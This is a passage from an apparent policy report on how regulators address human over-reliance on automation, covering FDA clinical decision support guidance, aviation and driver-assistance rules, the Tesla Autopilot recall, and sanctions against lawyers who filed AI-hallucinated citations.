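These objections apply to replacing general law with sector rules, but not to combining the two. Several frameworks already allow this. NIST expects organisations to write profiles that adapt its framework to a setting such as hiring. In the UK, ministers can make regulations that specify whether certain kinds of case have meaningful human involvement, so they could make Parliament's broad test more precise for lending, for example. Under the AI Act, sector authorities will enforce many of the general requirements, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board is supposed to keep national practice consistent.

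In a workable division, the general law would set definitions, record formats and the duties of providers of general-purpose assistants. It would also require every deployer of a high-risk system to test whether its reviewers catch errors. Sector regulators would decide how often to test, which errors matter most, how many cases a reviewer may handle and whether reviewers need a licence. A hospital could then keep one set of records for all its regulators, while its radiologists and recruiters had different caseload limits. This division is a judgement, and no experiment has compared it with the alternatives.

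A general duty that leaves the details to sector regulators can fail if those regulators never act. The duty then stays vague, and a deployer can cite the absence of sector limits as a reason to set none. Lawmakers could prevent this with a default that applies until a sector regulator replaces it, such as an independent second reading of a random sample of cases. They would also have to decide when a sector rule is good enough to displace the general one. The Commission already has to answer this question for the products on which it may limit Article 14.

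## How do medical regulators guard against clinicians' over-reliance?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to regulate some medical software partly based on whether clinicians can check its advice. Few sector rules depend so directly on how people use a system's output. The approach assumes that doctors who can see why the software recommends a treatment will judge the recommendation for themselves. The experiments described earlier only partly support that assumption.

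### The four criteria

Clinical decision support software helps doctors, nurses and pharmacists make decisions about patients. It ranges from alerts about drug interactions to suggested diagnoses. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without FDA review. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains that software escapes the definition only if it meets four criteria:

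1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
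4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The scan-reading software in the hospital example fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how carefully the radiologist checks its output. The same is true of AI that reads mammograms or tissue images. The exemption applies mainly to software that works from records, such as symptoms, diagnoses and finished test results.

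The fourth criterion addresses reliance, but it depends on the maker's intent. The maker must intend the software to enable review, and must not intend clinicians to rely primarily on its advice. Software does not become a device merely because a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is similarly limited, because it requires providers only to enable people to stay aware of automation bias.

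### What the 2026 revision changed

The FDA issued drafts of its guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. Companies may satisfy the statute in other ways, but the guidance describes which products the agency intends to pursue.

In the 2022 text, reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA discussed automation bias mainly under the third criterion. It reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer than one from a list of options, and that urgency increases the bias because it leaves no time to consider other information. The FDA therefore considered software that gave one specific diagnosis, or was used for time-critical decisions, to be directing clinicians, while the statute exempts only software that supports them. It also treated risk scores as specific answers.

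The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) by the law firm Covington. Covington does not see a fundamental deregulatory shift, because many of the earlier policies remain.

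| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Fail the third criterion | Several appear among the products the FDA does not intend to regulate |
| Time-critical software | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion and stays regulated |
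| Automation bias | Mainly under the third criterion | Under the fourth criterion, without the warning about single answers |
| Description of the algorithm | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

The first row is a decision by the FDA not to enforce the law. Software that gives one recommendation is still legally a device. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find it unclear why the FDA did not simply read the third criterion more broadly, and point out that its approach lets the agency withdraw the leniency later. They also note that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for a revision of this size.

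The condition that only one option be clinically appropriate is hard to apply. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge it. In one of the agency's examples, software suggests a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But the software has to determine that, and it can be wrong. Suppose it considers five causes of a patient's chest pain and mistakenly rules out four. The doctor then sees one diagnosis and no sign that the software considered others, whereas a list would have reminded her of them. The FDA expects a professional to review and finalise the output, but a single answer gives her less to review.

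The FDA's revision removed the discussion of automation bias from the third criterion, but the text under the fourth still defines the term, names errors of commission and omission, and explains that urgency makes the bias worse. The FDA also tells companies there that it considers both the level of automation and the time pressure on the clinician. It did delete its warning about single answers, the part of the discussion that applied to how software presents advice. Some lawyers told clients that the discussion of automation bias was gone. *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, an article on the legal news site JD Supra, reported that the revision "removes a discussion" of automation bias and time-critical decisions, and concluded that the FDA had widened the unregulated uses of software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) correctly describes the discussion as relocated.

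The move matters for urgent software because the new leniency covers only software that fails the third criterion and no other. A single-answer alert for a life-threatening condition also fails the fourth criterion, so it cannot benefit. Gonzalez and Newberger think the move makes no practical difference to urgent software, which was already a device, but they are right only about its legal status.

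The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete leftover wording. The National Law Review had noticed that the 6 January version still treated time-critical software as failing the third criterion in at least one place. In March, two FDA officials explained the change in a webinar. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, confirm that time pressure is no longer part of the third criterion but still counts under the fourth.

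### One heart risk score, two time spans

The FDA illustrates the role of time with software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test result. The FDA does not intend to regulate this software, but it does if the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras give the fourth criterion as the reason for regulating it.

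Suppose an old blood pressure reading in the record makes the score too low. With the long-term version, the doctor sees the score at a routine appointment and can measure the patient's blood pressure again, consult the guideline and revise the treatment at the next visit. With the 24-hour version, a doctor in an emergency department may have minutes to decide whether to send the patient home. If he follows the low score, she could have a heart attack before anyone looks at her again.

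The two situations differ in how long the doctor has to check the score and in whether anyone can correct the mistake afterwards. The FDA mentions only the time available, but whether the mistake can be corrected is probably a better reason for stricter regulation, because in the experiments described earlier, time limits made errors worse more than they made over-reliance more common.

Doctors rarely learn whether the long-term score's prediction about the next several years was right for a particular patient, and people who never see an adviser's errors tend to keep trusting it. Over-reliance could therefore last longer with the long-term score, which is unregulated, even though each mistake takes longer to do harm.

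Gonzalez and Newberger also point out that the FDA does not specify which prediction periods qualify for leniency. For example, software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant escapes enforcement, while software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements does not. A company whose software predicts risk over seven or 30 days has to guess whether it qualifies. The FDA also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, without naming any period.

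The prediction period is only a rough guide to how long a clinician has to consider a score. A long-term risk score that appears in the last minute of a ten-minute appointment may get less scrutiny than a 24-hour risk score that a ward team discusses on its morning round. The FDA judges software by its intended use and cannot adjust its rule for each clinic's schedule, but a health authority that inspects hospitals could.

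### Does showing the basis prevent over-reliance?

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state its purpose and intended users, identify the information it uses, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show relevant patient information and note any missing or unexpected data.

The last recommendation has the best support. In one FDA example, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a clinical guideline, and flags expected information that is missing from the record. A doctor can check the match in moments, and explanations reduce over-reliance when checking is much easier than doing the task unaided.

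A general description of the algorithm is less likely to help, because it tells a doctor how the software performs on average, and she needs to know whether it is wrong about her patient. It could give her a specific reason for doubt, for example if the developers had no data on patients over 80 and hers is 86. But she has to read the description and remember it at the right moment, and nearly a third of the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never opened an ordinary website to check an answer.

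Another FDA example shows how much the rule relies on clinicians' diligence. The FDA counts a program that ranks treatments for depression as a device because it does not supply the full reports of the studies behind the ranking, identify the studies that best match the patient, or point out considerations such as label warnings. A company that added all three would answer the FDA's stated objections and could sell the software without review. Few doctors will read trial reports during an appointment. In one case collected by the European Data Protection Supervisor, clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations. Full study reports may work better, but they need testing before anyone relies on them.

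In the experiment closest to the exempt software, a small test by Srinivasan and Thomason, doctors became less accurate when the AI added supporting reasons to every diagnosis.

The FDA also asks for less detail in its 2026 guidance than it did in 2022. It now wants companies to avoid "information overload" and put the most relevant information first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. It may help clinicians too, since they are more likely to read a short explanation, but a summary could become too vague to check. The FDA still sets some limit. For example, it counts a program that was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and recommends follow-up after a mammogram as a device, because the doctor cannot see what information the program used, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which factors led to the recommendation.

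The fourth criterion does little to address errors of omission, because a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation only if there is a recommendation. The FDA includes these errors in its definition of automation bias, whereas the AI Act does not mention them. Drug interaction alerts are among the FDA's examples of software that can qualify for the exemption. If the software lacks a particular interaction, a pharmacist who has come to depend on the alerts gets no warning and has nothing to review. The FDA advises companies to keep the underlying information up to date, which should make such gaps rarer but does not help anyone notice them.

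Only one sentence of the FDA's guidance on the fourth criterion points towards evidence of what clinicians actually do. It notes that in some cases developers "may need to perform usability testing". A company could show clinicians some wrong recommendations, with and without the displayed basis, and count how many they accept, but the guidance does not ask for that comparison.

### The dispute over evidence and authority

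In both versions, the FDA cites only one source on automation bias, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley objects that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice. Senator Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the Senate's health committee, raised a similar point in a letter to the FDA (Senate HELP Committee, 2024), asking what evidence the agency had reviewed and whether it had reports of harm to patients.

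The FDA's citation is poor, but automation bias in medicine is well documented. The 2023 experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists would have been a much better source to cite. The evidence is thinner for the agency's two specific claims. The claim comparing single recommendations with lists, which the FDA dropped in 2026, is plausible, but none of the experiments described earlier tested it. The FDA kept its claim that urgency increases automation bias, on which results are mixed. Cassidy's request for incident reports was reasonable, but a lack of reports would prove little, because clinicians who accept wrong advice often never learn that it was wrong.

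The deeper disagreement is over who should deal with a clinician's misplaced trust. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition argued that the FDA was regulating the practice of medicine (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). It reasoned that if software is transparent enough for users to reach their own conclusions, their errors are a matter for the state boards that supervise doctors.

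This argument depends on whether transparency leaves clinicians free to reach their own conclusions. If a design leads many competent doctors to the same mistake, a state board that looks at one doctor at a time is unlikely to see the pattern, and it has no power over the design. But the coalition has a point about working conditions. The FDA does not set appointment lengths, so it cannot ensure that a doctor has time to review anything.

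The FDA rejected the petition in January 2025. According to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025), the agency argued that software giving one specific answer does not qualify because the statute refers to "recommendations" in the plural. It also replied that innovation has no value without assurance that devices are safe and effective. In answer to a separate petition, it denied that the guidance restricts doctors' free speech. None of the reasons Ropes & Gray reports addresses the evidence on automation bias. A year later, the FDA kept its interpretation of the third criterion but stopped enforcing it where only one option is appropriate.

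Cassidy also complained that the FDA had extended its reach without showing that the software was reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That phrase comes from a Cures Act provision that lets the government bring exempt software back under regulation by formal order after public comment. Using the provision would be slow and would require evidence about a specific product, and clinicians might rely on a faulty one for some time before anyone had that evidence.

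### Devices, insurers and patients

When software counts as a device, the FDA can ask for evidence of how people perform with it. In draft guidance from January 2025, summarised by Ropes & Gray, the agency recommended that companies consider testing the "human-AI team". For software that helps doctors read images, a company might show that doctors perform at least as well with it as they do alone or with another device.

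This is a stronger safeguard than a displayed explanation because it measures results, but it does not isolate over-reliance. In the hospital example, the better system got 20 of 1,000 scans wrong. A radiologist who made 30 errors on her own could pass the test by approving every AI reading unchecked, because her errors would fall to 20. To show over-reliance, a company would also have to report how often doctors accepted wrong outputs and how often they rejected correct ones.

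Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that in April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology software from premarket notification, which requires a company to submit a device to the agency before selling it. The petition covered software that detects or diagnoses abnormalities and software that prioritizes scans for doctors to review. The agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Those limits matter for over-reliance because a fall in accuracy is most dangerous when doctors have stopped expecting errors.

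California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to review treatment requests but prohibits the AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that judgement. The law thus focuses on wrongful refusals, the error that harms patients most directly.

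Requiring a physician to make the decision does not ensure that she thinks about it. She could sign a long list of refusals prepared by software, and her signature would look the same as if she had spent an hour on each file. Her employer also saves money when she agrees to a refusal. The California law requires a clinician to decide but sets no minimum time for each case. The FDA's fourth criterion calls for information that a clinician could use to disagree with the software, but it does not address her working conditions.

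The FDA's exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, so software that advises patients or their carers is a device even if it displays its reasoning in full. One of the agency's examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. The distinction makes sense, since most patients lack the training to check a recommendation. Other FDA policies leave some low-risk patient software alone, although Arnold & Porter (2022) concluded that the 2022 guidance had narrowed that leniency.

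On the same day as the January 2026 revision, the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products such as fitness watches. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, these products may now estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes if they make no claims about disease. They may suggest seeing a professional but may not describe a reading as abnormal. A user who receives no such suggestion could assume he is healthy and put off seeing a doctor, an error of omission that no clinician would be in a position to catch.

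## How do aviation and driving rules keep people attentive?

The FDA exempts clinical software on the assumption that clinicians will check its advice if they have the means. Transport rules rely less on that assumption. US airlines must train pilots to fly without automation and assign one pilot to monitoring. Under a United Nations regulation, cars with advanced driver assistance must track the driver's hands and eyes, and stop if the driver ignores their warnings. An inspector can observe whether most of these requirements are met, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that people will act when needed. In an experiment at Volvo, some drivers held the wheel and looked at the road but still did not act.

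### Flying by hand and monitoring the autopilot

Aviation regulators try to preserve pilots' manual flying skills. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Its analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and it warned that constant use of the autopilot could weaken a pilot's ability to recover from a dangerous situation. The advice had no legal force and set no minimum number of hand-flown flights. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, still mentions only "encouraging" pilots to hand-fly on occasion.

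Section 121.423 of the US aviation regulations, which airlines had to meet by March 2019, requires pilots to practise in a simulator. They must fly by hand at low speed and with unreliable airspeed readings, and recover from stalls. This teaches them what a faulty instrument looks like, which they might not see in years of normal flights. None of the binding rules described so far requires hospitals to simulate such failures for their radiologists.

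US rules also limit a two-pilot crew to eight or nine hours of flying in a duty period, depending on when the period starts. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, by comparison, offers reviewers only "necessary support".

Section 121.544 requires a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to monitor the flight under the airline's procedures. Typically, one pilot enters a new altitude into the autopilot and the other checks the display and confirms it aloud, so a wrong entry goes uncorrected only if both pilots miss it.

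Having several people monitor a system fails when they all trust it. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slowly at San Francisco and hit a sea wall, killing three passengers. The crew expected the automatic throttle to hold the speed, but it was in a mode that did not, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit reacted in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had relied too much on automation they did not fully understand. The two people who check biometric matches under the AI Act could fail in the same way.

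Certification also covers cockpit design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) specification CS 25.1302 and a matching US rule from 2013 require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help the crew manage errors a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. This is stricter than the awareness duty in Article 14 of the AI Act. A clear display of the throttle's mode would count towards compliance, but a paragraph in the manual would not be enough. The rule applies to new designs, so it did not cover the Boeing 777, which dates from the 1990s.

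### Europe's proposals for AI in aviation

Article 108 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules, but Article 14 does not apply directly to certified aircraft equipment. To prepare for this, EASA has proposed detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment from November 2025.

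EASA's proposed specifications are general. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they include guidance on human factors and cover AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit them into the rules for each part of aviation. Until the EU adopts binding rules based on them, the proposals only indicate what the regulator will expect.

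EASA's earlier guidance divides human-AI teaming into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI carries out tasks under a fixed division of work. In collaboration, the person and the AI share a picture of the situation and can reassign tasks as they go. Errors of omission seem more likely in collaboration, because a pilot may believe the AI is still monitoring something it has handed back.

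EASA's levels describe how the person and the machine share the work, which is closer to what causes over-reliance than the harm-based grades in general frameworks. The levels leave out working conditions, but aviation regulates those separately.

### Hands and eyes on the road

Car drivers get no simulator sessions and have no second pilot, so driving rules make the car monitor the driver. Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches while the driver supervises and remains responsible, which engineers call Level 2. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions for approving such systems and took effect in September 2024. According to its introduction, the better the system, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it, until they may mistake it for full self-driving.

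The system must be off at the start of each trip. It may activate only if the driver has fastened her seat belt and the car can monitor her attention. The table gives the deadlines for the car to react if she looks away from the road while driving faster than 10 km/h. The distances assume a steady 130 km/h.

| Time since she looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask her to look at the road | 180 m |
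| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 290 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell her to take control immediately | 470 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

If a driver using a driver-assistance system takes her hands off the wheel, the car must remind her to put them back after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that she is watching the road. If the car has begun a safe stop more than once, she can't use the system again until she restarts the car.

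Drivers have some room to evade the limits. A glance at the road may count as renewed attention after only 200 milliseconds, so a driver could look at her phone for four seconds at a time. Manufacturers must have a strategy against such repeated glances, but they can decide the details.

A more basic weakness is that manufacturers can show they have avoided over-reliance, as the regulation requires, by meeting its rules on information, monitoring and warnings. They do not have to show that drivers step in when the system makes a mistake. UNECE concedes that monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", as when a driver looks at the road but thinks about something else. The regulation also bans misleading descriptions of the system and requires free instruction material, though it states that nobody can guarantee drivers will understand it.

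Manufacturers must report crashes to the authority that approved the vehicle. At least once a year, they must also report how often cars began a safe stop because the driver did not respond, along with the distance driven. Medical regulators have no comparable count of how often clinicians stop paying attention.

Regulators are allowing these systems to do more. *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026), on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, describes changes that strengthen monitoring but also let the car start manoeuvres by itself off the highway and while it is not asking for hands on the wheel. China's representative asked for evidence that earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group answered that each round added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. Norway also warned that the changes might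 bring assistance too close to automated driving. The countries adopted the changes in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026).

### The Volvo experiment

Researchers at Volvo had already tested whether watching the road is enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

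The researchers explicitly told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The Financial Times column cites this result, as "almost 30 per cent", to show that people trust machines despite warnings. For a regulator, the finding is more worrying than that, because a camera would have classed these drivers as attentive. The researchers concluded that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act.

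Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) studied 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Having to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how the drivers responded. All those who crashed had reported high trust that the car would avoid the object, so their over-trust led directly to over-reliance.

The rate on real roads may well be lower, since people on a test track may assume the researchers will keep them safe, and few drivers would fear a garbage bag. It could also be higher, because the drivers had only half an hour to get used to the system, while owners have years. The Volvo researchers recommend designing automation that either doesn't depend on the driver or makes it unmistakable when the driver has to act. Regulation 171 takes the second approach, mostly by checking where the driver looks.

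### The Autopilot recall

The United States does not belong to the agreement under which countries apply Regulation 171. Its National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order or negotiate a recall when a defect appears. NHTSA's largest case on over-reliance concerns Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises an analysis of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because it had too little data or the other vehicle was at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

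- 211 collisions with something ahead, in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe
- 145 cars that left the road in slippery conditions
- 111 cars that left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering

At least 13 fatal crashes involved foreseeable misuse of Autopilot. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it because it did a great deal and was easy to switch on, while its checks on their attention were weak. The agency called this mismatch a "critical safety gap". It was willing to treat predictable over-reliance as a product defect, even though the driver was legally responsible. The crash count does not show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, which would require crash rates per mile.

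Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. A software update enlarged the warnings, tightened monitoring just after activation and near traffic lights, and introduced a one-week suspension for repeated inattention. It also added a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, to reduce confusion about which functions were active.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot and opened another into whether the remedy, a software update, had worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began. Owners of cars already on the road had to opt in to the new way of activating Autopilot, and drivers could change the setting while driving. Quartz reports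 that when Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, covered the camera and rested one hand on the wheel, the car gave no warning.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, had received the update by January 2026. This high completion rate does not show whether the drivers are attentive. The investigation into the remedy appears to still be open as of December 2026.

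Regulators have turned to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that in March NHTSA escalated an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. The investigation concerns nine crashes in which the software did not quickly alert drivers that fog or other poor conditions had impaired its cameras. Even a driver who obeys every warning is at risk if the warning comes too late. A separate investigation covers traffic violations. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September a member of Congress asked NHTSA to act on misuse, citing 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas.

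In March 2026 the NTSB found that over-reliance had also contributed to two fatal crashes of Ford cars using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The cars hit stationary vehicles in 2024 and killed three people. CBT News, a trade outlet, reports that neither driver tried to brake and that the NTSB criticised Ford's driver monitoring. Alcohol was also an issue. Ford correctly pointed out that investigators had found no equipment failures in BlueCruise, but this does not answer the criticism of its design. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

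### What other sectors could copy

Limits on when a system may run are the easiest rules to transfer to other sectors. Regulation 171 requires driver assistance to stay off when the car detects conditions outside the system's boundaries. Scan-reading software could likewise reject images from a machine it was not tested on. A hospital could also suspend a radiologist's access to the software if she repeatedly missed its errors in practice cases, much as Tesla suspends drivers' access to Autopilot. Suspensions would increase the backlog of scans, so the hospital has a reason to avoid them unless a rule requires them.

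Attention monitoring works poorly for office work. An office system can record how long a file was open and which documents the clerk read, but not whether she followed the reasoning. Such a log can prove that a review did not happen, for example if she approved a 40-page file in two seconds, but it can't prove that one did. The Volvo drivers looked straight at the obstacle, but it was at least clear within seconds whether they responded correctly by braking or steering, whereas a clerk's approval does not show whether her response was correct.

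Accident investigation is also hard to copy in areas such as welfare, where a wrongly refused benefit leaves no clear sign that something went wrong. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what they find. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system that collects mistakes that did no harm.

Road regulators have much less information to work with than aviation regulators. No federal rule requires driver-assistance systems to record crash data, so manufacturers often cannot report properly, according to a CNN report carried by the local broadcaster KTVZ. Hill and Parkinson (2026) found in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn.

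Attention monitoring would intrude more on a clerk's privacy than on a driver's. A driver accepts a camera in her own car for the length of a trip, but a clerk would face one all day, run by an employer who could use the footage to rank or dismiss her. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to explain how their system handles privacy, which does little to protect an employee. The AI Act bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under its recitals, detecting fatigue in pilots or drivers does not count as inferring emotions, so some attention monitoring may be lawful. But the Act lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as a high-risk use. A regulator could avoid many of these problems by checking a sample of the clerk's decisions instead of watching her face.

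A more basic objection is that these rules may demand something people cannot do. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reviews research showing that people supervise automation poorly even for short periods, and that their minds wander when the task is monotonous. An alarm can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but it can't make the task less monotonous. The driver may then serve mainly to take the blame, a role that researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

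Reversing the roles would avoid this. With automatic emergency braking, the driver does the driving and the system intervenes only when she is about to hit something. A radiologist could similarly read every scan herself and have the AI flag what she may have missed. She could still dismiss a correct alert or come to rely on the software to catch her mistakes, but she would have to look at every scan. Like recording her own reading first, this would use up most of the time the AI saves, so a hospital is unlikely to choose it for routine work unless required to.

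## How do rules for public bodies, banks, courts and armed forces address uncritical approval?

Transport regulators try to keep the operator attentive. Rules for courts, public bodies, banks and armed forces more often make a person answerable for a decision and leave the checking to them. This is easy for regulators because nobody has to count cases or monitor where people look. But there is little experimental evidence for its assumption that people look harder for mistakes when they expect to answer for them. It also works only if someone discovers the mistake and the person who signed could have prevented it. Litigation comes closest to meeting both conditions, so it is the fairest test of this approach.

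### Lawyers and invented cases

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions. American lawyers who file these "hallucinations" break rules that predate chatbots. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) explained in a letter to the Senate that anyone who signs a filing in a federal civil case affirms under Rule 11 that it rests on existing law or a non-frivolous argument, and that the judge can punish breaches. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that lawyers must read and confirm the authorities they rely on, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

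This duty is much more specific than Article 14 of the EU AI Act because it specifies who must check and what they must check. The check is also easy, since a lawyer can look up a case in minutes, and opposing counsel has good reason to do the same. If holding someone responsible prevents uncritical approval in any setting, it should do so in court filings.

The first prominent failure was *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, in which a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. ChatGPT had supplied at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's worldwide database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers rulings in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It contained 712 decisions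 at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

Some of these lawyers had their work reviewed, but badly. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of its 60 cases did not exist. He then filed two more documents with false citations, and in February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost the case. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude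 to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Seven of the quotations he filed were invented or misrepresented. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

In an Illinois case, a partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of a brief, and other partners reviewed it before filing. Each reviewer could assume that someone else had checked the cases. The partner who used ChatGPT said she knew that AI could hallucinate, but not that it could invent case law. Lead counsel said he did not consider checking cases part of his final review. The firm's policy required lawyers to "meticulously review" AI output, and several of its lawyers had published articles about the danger. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*.

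### Do the sanctions work?

In October 2026, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the database. Only 158 of them recorded a payment of more than a dollar, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. The median payment among the 158 was $3,000. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) describes a far larger penalty, an order for a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs.

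Suppose a lawyer working for a fixed fee files a brief with 58 citations, the number in the Illinois brief, and needs five minutes to check each one. At $300 an hour, the checks cost her about $1,450. If the only penalty is a $3,000 fine, checking saves her money only if it lowers the chance of a fine by more than 48 percentage points. Most lawyers could also lose clients or their licence after a public order. Those consequences, and professional pride, probably deter them more than the typical financial penalty.

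The counts are not enough to tell whether the sanctions work. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers were also using AI more, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no errors or had errors that nobody noticed.

Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI and says that hallucinations are not a major problem overall. Delays in recording cases may explain part of the decline. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its 2,334 cases date from before 2026, but it contained only 712 when that year began. That would mean more than 200 older decisions were added late, and the counts for recent quarters will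 probably grow too.

Better tools may also make the remaining errors harder to find. A lawyer who rarely sees an invented case has less reason to check whether the real cases support her argument. The other side in the Illinois case found fourteen citations to real cases that did not support the argument, besides the invented case. Answers from specialist tools still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that look up sources before they respond.

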